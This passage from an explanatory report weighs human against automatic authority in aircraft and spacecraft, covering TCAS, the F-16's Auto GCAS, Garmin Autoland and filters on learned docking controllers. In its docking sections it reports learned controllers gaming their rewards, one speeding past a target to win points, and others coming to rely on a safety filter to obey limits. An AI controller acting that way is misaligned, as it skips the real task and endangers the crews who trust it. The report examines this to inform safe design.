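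*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation agency, the BFU, identified the late controller instruction and the Tupolev's descent against its TCAS advisory as immediate causes of the collision. It also blamed incomplete and partly contradictory rules. The Tupolev's operations manual treated controllers' instructions as the most important safeguard and TCAS as an additional aid. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which crews could take to mean that the controller had priority. The DHL crew's manual clearly put the advisory first. Blaming the Tupolev pilots alone would be unfair, because they followed the order of priority in their own manual.

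The industry had already had a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people nearly collided after a trainee controller gave an instruction that conflicted with TCAS (Albright, 2012, *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*). US rules already directed pilots to follow TCAS in such a conflict, but the international rules did not. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets the international rules, made TCAS's priority explicit in 2003.

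The rule briefly takes away the controller's authority over the aircraft's height, and pilots may refuse an advisory only if following it would endanger the aircraft, for example by stalling it or flying it into the ground. They need this exception because a TCAS advisory can be correct about the traffic without accounting for a mountain below. Some newer Airbus aircraft can fly the manoeuvre on autopilot, and the crew can disconnect it.

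### The F-16's automatic ground collision system

TCAS depends on the pilot being able to respond. An F-16 pilot may be unable to, because hard turns can drain blood from the brain and make the pilot pass out. A pilot can also lose track of which way is up while concentrating on a target. The US AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. The laboratory, which helped develop Auto GCAS, estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes.

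The system repeats the same calculation throughout the flight:

1. It works out where the aircraft is and looks up the surrounding ground in a stored map of terrain heights.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began an escape immediately. The calculation includes the aircraft's speed, dive angle and bank.
3. It compares that path with the terrain, adding a margin for errors in the map and the aircraft's position. If the path clears the terrain, it leaves the pilot alone.
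4. When the escape path is about to touch the margin, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. Its designers set this point later than a pilot would normally act.
5. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, it returns control to the pilot.

A simplified example shows how late this can be. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees with a speed of 600 feet per second, so it loses 300 feet of height every second. Rolling level takes one second and costs 300 feet. In a 5 g pull, about 1 g offsets gravity and the other 4 g bend the path upwards. With gravity at 32.2 feet per second squared, the curve has a radius of

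600² ÷ (4 × 32.2) ≈ 2,800 feet.

The height lost in levelling out from a 30-degree dive is

2,800 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 375 feet.

The escape therefore needs about 675 feet. With a margin of 125 feet, the system would act at 800 feet above the ground. If a pilot would normally pull up by 1,100 feet, the system would act one second later. The real calculation also allows for the time the force takes to build up and for ground that is not flat.

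#### Why preventing collisions comes last

Hobbs and Li list the system's requirements in order: "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions." Preventing collisions is the system's whole purpose, but it makes sense to put it last. The F-16 flew without the system for decades, and most flights never need it. If the system does nothing, a pilot is as safe as before, but a mistaken 5 g pull near another aircraft in formation could kill two people who were in no danger.

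If avoiding harm comes first, the system should not intervene when it cannot rely on its own information. It runs hardware and software checks before it requests a manoeuvre. Flight computers usually detect faults by comparing several copies of the same data and accepting the majority, but the majority can be wrong, as it was when the A321's sensors froze.

Non-interference comes second because fighter pilots fly low and dive towards the ground on purpose. If the system pulled up during a normal attack, it would spoil the mission, and pilots would switch it off, so it would prevent no collisions. This order therefore probably saves more pilots than putting collision prevention first, although it means accepting some crashes because the system held back. Hobbs and Li add that designers need to be able to adjust such systems, since an intervention that is a nuisance on one mission may be welcome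 on another.

#### The pilots it has saved

The count of 13 pilots in 12 F-16s dates from 2023 or earlier and does not appear to have risen. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the manufacturer's page, still listed the same figures in August 2026. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three single-seat F-22s, which would bring the total to 16 pilots in 15 aircraft, but this total is less certain because it relies on a secondary report.

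Before the system entered service, an official quoted by DefenceTalk projected that it would save 10 people and 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining life. It has already saved more than 10 people, by the manufacturer's and the Air Force's own counts. Nobody can prove that each pilot would otherwise have died, but some cases leave little doubt. Popular Science describes two pilots who passed out over Nevada about six months apart and survived because the system took over.

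Delaying the system also left pilots at risk. The Air Force began installing it in September 2014, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died that November and December in separate crashes into the ground or sea.

#### Whether pilots trust it

Nhut Ho and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots during the system's first year in service and published the results in 2017. Most pilots accepted and trusted it but kept what the researchers called healthy scepticism. Reports of pilots it had saved increased their trust. They tended to blame faults on particular pieces of hardware instead of the whole system. This made their trust less fragile than predicted by one pilot, who had expected colleagues to switch the system off after one mistake.

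The interviews also revealed a risk with the display, which shows two markers that move towards each other as an automatic pull-up approaches. Ho and colleagues found that these markers could change how pilots flew, since they show how close pilots can get before the system acts. In a related study, Joseph Lyons and colleagues found that inexperienced pilots trusted the system about as much as experienced ones but reported more potential for complacency. Both studies relied on what pilots said, so neither shows that pilots took more risks as a result. They do give instructors a reason to teach that the system is a last resort and that its markers are not a guide to how low to fly.

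According to Defence Blog, the pilot can override the system but does not have to do anything for it to work. This makes sense because an unconscious pilot cannot approve a pull-up, while a conscious one can stop a mistaken pull-up if there is time. The system is an example of what engineers call run time assurance, the use of a simple monitor to correct a complex controller.

### An emergency landing with two conscious pilots

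Garmin's Emergency Autoland takes control for the rest of the flight, whereas Auto GCAS takes it for seconds. Garmin developed Autoland after a Learjet lost cabin pressure in October 1999 and flew on for nearly four hours with its pilots unresponsive, then crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people on board. A pilot or passenger can start Autoland with one button, and it can also start itself, for example if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft. It picks an airport using factors such as runway length, weather and terrain, flies there, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines.

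Autoland's first emergency use came on 20 December 2025, and the pilots were not incapacitated. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when it lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks. The aircraft's emergency descent mode and Autoland engaged automatically, and the crew let them continue.

Thurber, in *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation*, quotes the operator's reasons for leaving Autoland in control. The aircraft was in cloud and ice over mountains, the crew did not know why the pressure had failed, and they could not take back some of Autoland's functions and leave it the rest. They let it choose the airport, fly the route and approach, and land, while they watched the system, tried to talk to controllers, and stood ready to take over if it went wrong.

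Autoland handled the radio badly for a crew that was awake. It repeatedly and falsely announced "pilot incapacitation". The Air Current reports that the pilots could use only the emergency frequency unless they cancelled the automatic landing. The controller at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, described the aircraft as having no radio, cleared it to land on any runway and held other traffic. The aircraft landed safely, but the people on the ground were misinformed about who was in charge. A button that let the crew report that they were conscious and supervising would have corrected this while leaving Autoland in control.

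The crew's decision was harder to judge than its result suggests, because Garmin and the FAA had certified Autoland on the assumption that nobody on board could fly. This let them accept lower reliability than they would demand of an airliner's automatic landing system, though Garmin has not disclosed which requirements the authorities relaxed. As an invented example, suppose an emergency system crashes once in 1,000 landings. Those are excellent odds for passengers whose pilot is unconscious and who would otherwise almost certainly die, but a healthy crew who would crash only once in 100,000 landings would be 100 times more likely to crash if they used the system.

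The King Air pilots were somewhere between those cases. They were conscious but wearing masks in an aircraft with an unexplained fault. US law allows a pilot in command to depart from normal rules in an emergency. Leaving Autoland on was reasonable given what they knew, but they may not have known enough. The flight manual limited Autoland to cases of pilot incapacitation and did not mention that it cannot abandon a landing and try again. A crew that plans to take over if something goes wrong needs to know this limitation before the aircraft nears the runway.

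AVbrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* reports that the FAA opened an investigation but would not say what it was examining. Garmin told The Air Current that it was learning from the event. *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reports that more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland by October 2026. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) counts only one recorded emergency use. One safe landing is encouraging, but it is very little evidence of how often the system would fail.

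### The case for and against final human authority

The best reason to give pilots the last word is that they may know something the designers did not allow for. The Hudson captain judged that he could not reach a runway and chose the river, which is not in a database of airports. A fixed rule can use only the evidence its sensors supply, but pilots can recognise a false activation from other evidence, as the Qantas captain did when he stopped using his own display and flew by the standby instruments.

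Fairness is also a reason to give the pilot final authority. The law makes the pilot in command answerable for the flight, and it seems wrong to hold someone answerable for an aircraft that refuses their commands. But this argument applies only when the pilot can use that authority. An unconscious F-16 pilot cannot, and a pilot who needs three seconds to understand a danger cannot prevent a collision that is two seconds away.

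For conventional automation, the dispute over who has the last word is closer to one between engineers and pilots, although supporters of human authority sometimes describe it as one between people and machines. The engineers who set an Airbus's limits had months to think, test and consult pilots, but they could not see the situation in which a limit would matter. The pilot can see it, but may be startled or mistaken. The engineers' judgement is usually better for well-understood dangers that unfold quickly, and the pilot's for unusual problems that leave time to think.

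A pilot may also mean to cause harm. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings A320 locked the captain out of the cockpit, set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet, and flew into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The aircraft's envelope protection did not stop him because it keeps an aircraft from stalling or breaking up, not from flying into terrain. An automatic pull-up might have stopped him, but he presumably would have switched it off if he could.

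Preventing a pilot from deliberately crashing an airliner would require a system that a pilot alone cannot override, but every honest crew would then be exposed to the system's mistakes. Suppose a pilot deliberately crashes an airliner once in 100 million flights, and the system would prevent every such crash. If the system itself caused a fatal accident more than once in 100 million flights, it would kill more people than it saved, assuming the accidents were equally deadly. Designers would find it very hard to demonstrate that reliability before putting the system into service.

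Designers could require both pilots to agree before switching off automatic ground-collision protection. That would have stopped the Germanwings co-pilot, who was alone, but it would also prevent an honest pilot from switching the protection off if the other pilot had collapsed. Letting someone on the ground approve the override would solve that problem, but an attacker might imitate that person or block the radio link. Deliberate misuse is therefore a good argument for having automatic protection, but a much weaker one for making it impossible for pilots to cancel.

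### When automatic takeover is defensible

An automatic takeover can be justified without certainty that the pilot has failed. What matters is how likely the danger is and how much harm a mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that the aircraft will crash unless the automation acts, *L* the harm the takeover would then prevent, and *F* the harm it would cause if there was no need for it. Taking over is expected to reduce harm when

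*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *F*.

Suppose a mistaken automatic pull-up does one-fiftieth as much harm as a crash. The takeover is then worthwhile if the probability *p* that the aircraft would otherwise crash is above 1/51, or about 2%.

This also helps to explain why Auto GCAS waits. In 10,001 hypothetical dives, 10,000 pilots are in control and one is unconscious. If the system acted early in every dive, only one of its 10,001 interventions would be needed, far below 2%. By the latest moment at which pilots normally pull up, 9,990 have done so, leaving ten who are late but would still recover and the one who is unconscious. Because a pilot's failure to act by then is evidence that something is wrong, the chance that a takeover is needed has risen to 1 in 11, or about 9%.

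The calculation leaves out who suffers the harm. An F-16 pilot is usually both the person the system might save and the person it might hurt. On an airliner, passengers are exposed to the same mistakes without having chosen the system or learned how to fly. Their consent is impractical, so the case for taking control has to be strong enough to justify the risk to them. It is strongest when all of the following hold:

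- The danger is grave, and the pilot cannot act or has no realistic time left to act. A system that takes over merely because it has a better plan should recommend the plan instead.
- Independent evidence supports the intervention. The system should not take control on the strength of one sensor, and it should stand down if it cannot tell which data is right. A system meant for unconscious pilots may have to continue with imperfect data, because standing down would leave nobody flying.
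- The action is as small and brief as the danger allows. A pull-up can end after a few seconds, but an automatic landing cannot hand control to someone who is unconscious.
- A capable pilot can cancel the action quickly, with a control that crews have practised using. Where cancelling one part means losing everything, as with Autoland, designers should consider letting the pilot take back the radio or choose another airport.
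- Pilots know what triggers the takeover, what it will do and what it cannot do. Controllers need to know who is flying, and passengers need simple instructions if they may have to start the system themselves.
- Someone independent of the manufacturer has tested both its failures to act and its false activations, under the conditions in which people will really use it.

Envelope protection meets the first condition less clearly than Auto GCAS, because it limits pilots who are awake and may have time to act. It is still defensible when it prevents a stall that a startled pilot would cause, as long as the crew can quickly override it when the data is false. Autoland meets the first condition when the pilots are unconscious. If they are awake and able to land, using it needs a different justification, and Garmin would have to show how well it performs under a crew's supervision.

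## A learned controller docking a spacecraft, worked through

Auto GCAS corrects a human pilot's commands. Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) have tested the same arrangement on simulated spacecraft, with a learned controller in the pilot's place. In their docking example, which is simple enough to follow by hand, one small spacecraft, the deputy, approaches another, the chief. A speed limit is supposed to stop the deputy from arriving too fast.

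Neither spacecraft in AFRL's version has anyone on board. To show what is at stake for people, this example makes the deputy a supply craft and the chief a small station whose crew watches the approach and can intervene.

### State, action and policy

In the simplest version, both spacecraft move in two dimensions. The state is the set of four numbers that describes the situation at one moment: the deputy's height above the chief (*x*), its distance ahead of the chief along the orbit (*y*), and how fast each of these is changing. The action is the thrust the controller applies along each axis, up to 1 newton in either direction. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action.

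Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, used a small neural network as the policy. Each practice run began with the deputy at rest, 100 to 150 metres from the chief, and lasted up to 1,000 one-second steps. A run counted as a docking if the deputy came within 20 metres of the chief at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and as a crash if it entered that zone any faster. The model leaves out the last 20 metres, where a real spacecraft would have to line up and make contact.

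### How the two spacecraft move

A deputy that points at the chief and fires its thrusters will not travel in a straight line, because both are orbiting the Earth and a higher orbit is slower. The Clohessy-Wiltshire equations, published in 1960, describe the deputy's motion as someone on the chief would see it:

*ẍ* = 3*n*²*x* + 2*nẏ* + *F*ₓ/*m*

*ÿ* = −2*nẋ* + *F*ᵧ/*m*

One dot means a speed and two dots mean an acceleration. *F* is the thrust, *m* is the deputy's mass of 12 kilograms, and *n* is the angle the chief moves through each second as it orbits the Earth. AFRL uses *n* = 0.001027 radians per second, or one orbit about every 102 minutes. The values have become a standard test, and both *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) and *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) use them.

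The first term, 3*n*²*x*, makes a deputy above the chief drift further up. The terms containing 2*n* bend its path, because moving forwards pushes it up and moving up pushes it back. If the deputy starts at rest 100 metres above the chief and doesn't fire its thrusters, ten minutes later it will be 155 metres above and 23 metres behind.

The thrusters can easily overcome this drift. One newton accelerates 12 kilograms by 0.083 m/s every second, about 260 times the initial drift acceleration at 100 metres. The equations are approximate. They assume that the chief's orbit is circular and the two spacecraft are close together compared with their distance from the Earth. They also treat each spacecraft as a point, so they cannot show whether the deputy is about to hit a docking port or a solar panel.

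### What the reward pays for

The reward is the score that the controller is trained to increase. Hamilton and colleagues gave 1 point for docking and deducted 1 for a crash, for drifting more than 200 metres away, or for running out of time. They also added 0.0125 points for every metre the deputy moved closer and deducted the same amount for every metre it moved away.

In a run that starts 125 metres away, closing to 20 metres adds 105 × 0.0125, or about 1.3 points, and a successful docking brings the total to 2.3. A crash on arrival leaves a total of 0.3, the same as if the deputy stops just outside the docking zone and waits until time runs out. The station's crew would much prefer a spacecraft that waits to one that hits them.

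Training also favoured speed. Like most reinforcement learning, it used discounting, which makes later rewards count for less. At the rate Hamilton and colleagues chose, a point earned 100 seconds from now counts for about a third of a point earned immediately. Controllers trained without a penalty for speeding exceeded AFRL's speed limit for about half of their flight time when tested on their own.

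Suppose the designers instead want the deputy to stay close to the station. They award 1 point for every second within 30 metres and 100 points for docking, which ends the run. A deputy that arrives with 700 seconds left can dock for 100 points or hover for 700. It will hover, so the crew will not get its supplies. Rewarding each metre gained, as Hamilton and colleagues did, avoids this because hovering earns no points.

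Rewarding a controller for getting close to a target can also teach it to fly past without staying. CU Boulder reports that three of its doctoral students entered a 2026 contest set in Kerbal Space Program, a computer game with fairly realistic orbits. Their satellite had to approach a second one while a third tried to keep it away. The scenario was a long visit, as if for maintenance, but the rules required only a momentary approach. Under their learned controller, the satellite lured the third one away, flew far off, then sped past the target at full thrust and kept going.

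The students first thought something was wrong, then realised that the scoring made this a sensible strategy. It helped them finish second. On a real maintenance mission, the same manoeuvre would not repair anything and could cause a collision.

### A speed limit that falls with distance

AFRL's speed limit is

*v* ≤ *v*₀ + *v*₁*r*,

where *v* is the deputy's speed and *r* its distance from the chief. Hamilton and colleagues set *v*₀ to 0.2 m/s, the highest acceptable docking speed, and *v*₁ to 2*n*, or 0.002054 per second. At 1,000 metres the limit is

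0.2 + 0.002054 × 1,000 = 2.254 m/s.

AFRL's researchers have varied this limit between papers. In *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021) doubled the slope to 4*n*. *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls* (2024) keeps 2*n* but measures distance from the edge of a docking zone with a radius of 10 metres.

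| Distance from the chief | Slope 2*n* (2022) | Slope 4*n* (2021) | Slope 2*n*, measured from the docking zone (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 2.254 m/s | 4.308 m/s | 2.233 m/s |
| 100 m | 0.405 m/s | 0.611 m/s | 0.385 m/s |
| 10 m | 0.221 m/s | 0.241 m/s | 0.200 m/s |

The differences look small near the chief, but one of them lets a deputy obey the speed limit all the way in and still crash. In the 2022 version, the docking zone begins at 20 metres, where the limit is 0.241 m/s, but any speed above 0.2 m/s there counts as a crash. The 2024 version fixes this by setting the limit to exactly 0.2 m/s at the edge of the zone.

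The slope of 2*n* comes from the way spacecraft coast. With its thrusters off, a deputy can follow an ellipse around the chief, and in the two-dimensional version of the problem its speed on that ellipse never exceeds 2*n* times its distance from the chief. It can therefore wait there indefinitely without using fuel or breaking the limit. The limit does slow the approach. A deputy flying exactly at the limit would need about 19 minutes to get from 1,000 metres to 10.

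### The filter and one intervention

Run time assurance enforces such limits during the flight. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a way to separate safety from performance. A primary controller, which may be a person or a neural network, requests a command, and a filter passes the command on if it is safe and changes it if it is not. Engineers have to verify the filter but not the neural network, and they can replace the network without verifying the filter again.

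Hobbs and colleagues also caution that the filter should increase confidence in a controller that engineers already have some reason to trust, and that its guarantee fails if the real vehicle differs significantly from the model.

The filter also has to look ahead. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet hit anything but is no longer safe. A filter is useful only while the vehicle can still stay within its limits. The deputy can, because even in the worst case at 1,000 metres, slowing down as fast as the limit requires takes about 0.15 newtons, and the thrusters can supply 1 newton.

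Suppose the deputy is 100 metres behind the chief, closing at 0.400 m/s, just under the limit of 0.405. The controller requests full thrust towards the chief. One second later the deputy would be moving at 0.483 m/s and be 99.6 metres away, where the limit is 0.4045. The filter therefore looks for the safe command nearest to the one requested. If *a* is the acceleration it allows, the speed after one second must satisfy

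0.400 + *a* ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × (99.6 − *a*/2).

The largest *a* that works is about 0.0046 m/s², which takes a thrust of 12 × 0.0046 ≈ 0.055 newtons, so the filter cuts the commanded force by about 95%. If the controller commands full thrust again in the next second, the filter brakes gently with about 0.01 newtons, because the deputy is already at the limit and the limit is falling. The orbital terms are too small to change these figures noticeably.

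Dunlap and colleagues compared this method, which changes a command as little as possible, with a switching filter, which hands control to a backup controller when the requested command is unsafe. Switching is simpler but more abrupt. Filters also differ in how they decide what is safe. An explicit filter checks the state against a formula, like the one above, while an implicit filter simulates the path the spacecraft would take under the backup controller and checks that it stays within the limits.

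### Do controllers come to depend on the filter?

A controller trained with a filter may never learn to behave safely without one. Hamilton and colleagues tested this with an ablation study, in which researchers remove or change one part of a system at a time to see what that part contributes. They trained 880 controllers on the docking task and a simpler balancing task, varying the filter, the penalties and the learning method, then tested each controller 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off.

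The table gives averages for flat docking with an explicit switching filter and PPO, a common learning method that improves a policy using data from that policy's own attempts.

| How the controllers trained | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Seconds over the limit per run, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 |
| No filter, penalty for speeding | 67% | 68% | 1 |
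| Filter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Filter, penalty when it intervened | 88% | 89% | 1 |
| Filter, its corrections recorded as the controller's own choices | 0% | 0% | 18 |

Controllers that trained with the filter and without a penalty docked almost as often when the filter was off, but they broke the speed limit for 155 seconds of an average 230-second run. They had learned to rely on the filter to enforce the speed limit, which the success rate alone would not show.

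With an implicit switching filter, the dependence also showed in the success rate. Controllers trained without a penalty for interventions docked in 92% of tests with the filter and 34% without it. Those trained with the penalty had a smaller drop, from 73% to 46%. In the three-dimensional version, controllers trained with the penalty did about equally well with or without the filter.

Hamilton and colleagues found that controllers sometimes become dependent on the filter, and that this varied even among controllers that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. In a later summary from the same laboratory, *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues write that controllers will become dependent if the reward does not discourage it, for example by penalizing each intervention. That is good advice, but the drop from 73%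 to 46% means that designers cannot assume a penalty has worked and have to test the controller with the filter off.

Across all the experiments, a well-chosen penalty mattered more than the filter. Controllers trained with a penalty for speeding and no filter were consistently among the best when flying alone. Hardly any controllers trained with SAC, an alternative to PPO, learned to dock in the flat version. Hamilton and colleagues think this is partly because the reward values were chosen for PPO.

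Two newer studies, neither about spacecraft, found more benefit from training with a filter. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), removing the filter and its penalty made controllers for a cart balancing a pole and a four-rotor drone stray much further from their targets. In *FAITH* (2026), controllers that had not trained with the filter received less reward because they had not adapted to its corrections. These results do not contradict AFRL's, because training with a filter makes sense if it will always be there, but depending on it becomes dangerous when it fails or someone turns it off.

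### Language models at the controls

In principle, a language model can also control a spacecraft by reading its position as text and replying with a command. *Large Language Models as Autonomous Spacecraft Operators in Kerbal Space Program* (Carrasco, Rodriguez-Fernandez and Linares, 2025) reports an attempt at this in earlier rounds of the contest that the Colorado students entered. The software described the positions and speeds of two satellites to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, and turned replies such as "forward" and "left" into thrust. The task was to get as close as possible to a satellite that fled at full thrust when the pursuer came near.

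With a bare prompt, the model's closest approach averaged 328 metres, and more than a third of its runs across the pursuit scenarios failed, mostly because it did not issue a valid command. When the prompt included a worked example and an instruction to reason step by step, the average fell to 22 metres and no runs failed. Carrasco and colleagues also trained a small version of Meta's LLaMA 3 on 50 recorded flights by a simple autopilot. It averaged 30 metres, slightly better than the autopilot's 36. A human player averaged 6. The team's language models came second in the competition twice. However, these distances are for passing close to a target, which is much easier than docking with it.

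The experiments also exposed two problems that matter more in docking. The trained LLaMA models took over three seconds to respond. If AFRL's deputy held full thrust for that long, it would gain about 0.27 m/s, more than the speed limit at 10 metres. In another test, GPT-3.5 repeatedly overshot the target because its instructions included a mistaken hint to accelerate towards the other satellite, which had the same effect as a badly written reward.

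The team that won the 2026 contest beat 51 others using classical orbital mechanics instead of AI. Aerospace America's *Embry-Riddle Wins Annual Capture the Satellite Competition at AIAA SciTech Forum* (2026) reports that one of the winners saw a risk in relying on AI because its instructions are hard to explain.

Language models have since become far better at a different task in the same game. In Vals AI's *Time Horizon Index* (2026), a model has five days to attempt 30 missions, from landing on a moon to capturing an asteroid. It designs each rocket and writes a program to fly it. On 7 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 91% and GPT-6 Astra scored 90.5%, while the older GPT-5.5 scored 8%. The first 28 missions would take a person an estimated 90 to 120 hours.

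These scores come from single campaigns in which the models could test a design, watch it fail and try again, which a crew on a real approach can't do. They show that the best models can now write working flight software for a realistic game, but not that a model can safely choose each thrust as a spacecraft closes on a station. Engineers can inspect and test a program before launch, so writing the software is a safer job for a language model than flying the spacecraft.

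Researchers are exploring both roles. In *OrbitTAMP*, Takubo (2026) uses a language model to turn a plain-language request into part of a mission plan, then uses conventional planning software to ensure the spacecraft can fly it. In *Autonomous Reasoning for Spacecraft Control*, Jain and Linares (2026) trained a language model to control a simulated spacecraft's orientation directly and explain its decisions. Takubo's approach gives people more opportunity to intervene, because they can correct a plan before the spacecraft moves. They have little time to do so when an explanation arrives with a thrust command.

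### What the filter cannot do

A filter can sit between any of these controllers and the thrusters, but it enforces only the limits that engineers have written down. A deputy could obey the speed limit and still dock with the wrong station, or park 100 metres from the right one and never deliver its supplies.

Computer scientists distinguish safety, meaning that something bad never happens, from liveness, meaning that something good eventually does. The speed filter addresses only safety. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), which uses a language model to design docking controllers but not to fly them, calls its filter "a soft assurance, not a guarantee" because a poor controller can still miss the dock. Its strict test therefore also requires a controller to succeed in at least 80% of runs without once entering a forbidden zone. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) proves, for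 a simplified model, that a controller will both obey a speed limit and dock within a stated time, but the proof cannot establish that the crew still wants the spacecraft to dock.

The filter also depends on accurate sensor readings. Suppose a faulty sensor adds 90 metres to the deputy's measured distance. At the moment of contact, the filter would allow a speed of 0.2 + 0.002054 × 90 = 0.385 m/s. This is nearly twice the intended speed, and an impact at that speed would have almost four times the energy.

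Adding more limits helps. Hobbs and colleagues used 14 in their 2025 design, including limits on motion, power and temperature. But limits can conflict. If one protects the last of the fuel and another requires the deputy to brake, the designers must decide in advance which takes priority.

In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the fictional computer HAL 9000 kills most of its spacecraft's crew. The sequel explains that HAL could not reconcile its orders to report information accurately with its orders to hide the mission's purpose from the astronauts on duty. Real designers could make the same mistake as HAL's designers, who gave a system conflicting instructions and did not tell the crew. However, a docking filter has no secrets or motives, so HAL is no guide to how often real systems fail.

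### When a crew should be able to switch it off

Switching off the learned controller is different from switching off the filter. The crew should always be able to stop the controller, since the deputy can usually wait. Dunlap and colleagues allow for an operator to "pause" and investigate odd behaviour. A backup controller then takes over and can put the deputy on one of the ellipses where it coasts without fuel. In the 2025 AFRL design, the operator can also choose a different learned controller, change the filter's limits, or override the controller with scripted commands. Hobbs and colleagues had not yet tested that interface with operators.

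There is also a good reason to let people override the filter. AFRL's formula limits speed in every direction, including away from the station. Suppose the crew sees the deputy leaking propellant 10 metres away and orders it to retreat to 100 metres. The retreat would take about five minutes within the speed limit, but could take 47 seconds at full thrust. Designers could fix this problem by limiting only the speed of approach, which would be better than relying on an override. But they will not foresee every emergency, and a crew looking out of a window may notice that the filter is using the wrong distance.

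The ablation study shows that a crew that switches off only the filter may be left with a learned controller that docks 34% of the time instead of 92%, or one that ignores the speed limit. Any switch that overrides the filter should therefore also disconnect the learned controller and hand the deputy to a person or a tested script.

Both the station's crew and the operators on the ground should be able to stop an approach or order a retreat without the other's consent. But the ground should need the crew's agreement to exceed the speed limit towards the station, because the crew would be hurt in a collision. The two groups have to settle these rules before the approach begins, because a deputy flying at the limit covers the last 10 metres in about 48 seconds.

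The crew also needs to see how often the filter intervenes. In the ablation study, controllers trained with a filter but no penalty for triggering it did so in about 242 of every 349 seconds, while those trained with a penalty triggered it about once per run. The 2025 interface shows operators both the command the controller requested and the one the filter allowed. If the filter is changing two out of three commands, the crew has good reason to stop the approach, even if the spacecraft has never exceeded a limit.

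## Crew control and automation in human spaceflight

Space station crews monitor spacecraft that dock automatically, and NASA requires that astronauts be able to take over from the automation in the capsules they ride in. Since before the first orbital flight, astronauts and engineers have argued about how much of the flying a crew should do. Both sides can cite past flights as evidence, because crews have failed on some and automation has failed on others.

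### From Mercury to self-docking capsules

Mercury, the first American spacecraft to carry people, could fly a whole mission automatically, and NASA launched a chimpanzee in one before it launched an astronaut. The first astronauts were test pilots, and they pressed for a window and better hand controls. In February 1962, John Glenn became the first American to orbit the Earth. A thruster fault disrupted his spacecraft's automatic steering. He flew the last part of the flight by hand, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Astronaut Question*.

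The Soviet Union gave its cosmonauts less to do. *Human and Robotic Exploration*, part of a NASA collection on space history, summarises research by the historian Slava Gerovitch, who found that Soviet engineers often saw the person on board as a "weak link" in the control system. Before Yuri Gagarin's flight in April 1961, engineers locked his manual controls with a three-digit code because they feared that weightlessness might impair his judgement. They put the code in an envelope on board, but several colleagues also told it to him. Four years later, the automatic system on Voskhod 2 failed to point the craft for its return, so Pavel Belyayev pointed it by hand. He and Alexei Leonov landed far off course in a snowy forest, but survived.

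In March 1966, a stuck thruster set the American Gemini 8 spinning while it was docked to a target vehicle and out of touch with Houston. Neil Armstrong and David Scott suspected the target and undocked, but the fault was in their own craft, which then spun faster. They were close to blacking out when Armstrong, without help from the ground, turned off the main thrusters and stopped the spin with a separate set meant for re-entry.

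Astronauts have also asked for more automation. The Apollo 8 crew wanted a computer to handle the slow roll that kept the Sun from overheating one side of their spacecraft, so that all three could sleep at once. After Apollo 11, Michael Collins advised NASA to automate a job that had required him to type hundreds of digits without a mistake.

The American and Soviet approaches have since converged. Shuttle pilots normally flew by hand only for the last half-mile before docking and the last ten miles before landing. Russia's Soyuz, SpaceX's Crew Dragon and Boeing's Starliner all dock automatically, with manual control for emergencies. Nearly all rockets climb to orbit automatically because their thrust is so great that a small steering error would send them off course.

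Former shuttle astronaut Ken Bowersox gave Smithsonian magazine an example of what a crew can add. Before a spacewalk to repair the Hubble Space Telescope, his crew was letting air out of the airlock when they saw the telescope's solar panels shaking. They closed the valve and the shaking stopped. The escaping air had been pushing on the panels, a problem nobody had foreseen and no computer on board could detect.

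### What NASA's rules require

NASA calls a spacecraft human-rated if it is safe enough to carry people, makes good use of their abilities, and can bring them back from an emergency. NASA's current standard copies its technical requirements unchanged from an older directive (NASA, 2023). These requirements apply to NASA's own missions, so a private flight without NASA astronauts does not have to meet them.

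NASA's *HR-51* requires that the crew be able to control the spacecraft's path and attitude manually. The one exception is the climb through the atmosphere, if designers have determined that structural and thermal limits cancel out the benefits of manual control. *HR-42* requires that the crew also be able to override higher-level automation, including an automatic abort or change of mode, unless switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe.

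The crew can overrule the software even when the software is right, except when a handover would be catastrophic. This is closer to Boeing's approach to airliner protections than to Airbus's. But designers have to work out beforehand which handovers those are, and a crew facing a fault the designers did not foresee may find the exception too wide or too narrow.

The standard defines manual control as the ability to bypass automation and reach any path or attitude the craft is capable of, so a button that tells the autopilot to retreat would not be enough. NASA calls a spacecraft "autonomous" if it can operate without help from Earth, even if a person is flying it, whereas Tokadlı and Dorneich use "autonomy" for software that can set goals and act with little human direction. A Mars ship could therefore be autonomous in NASA's sense with very little such software.

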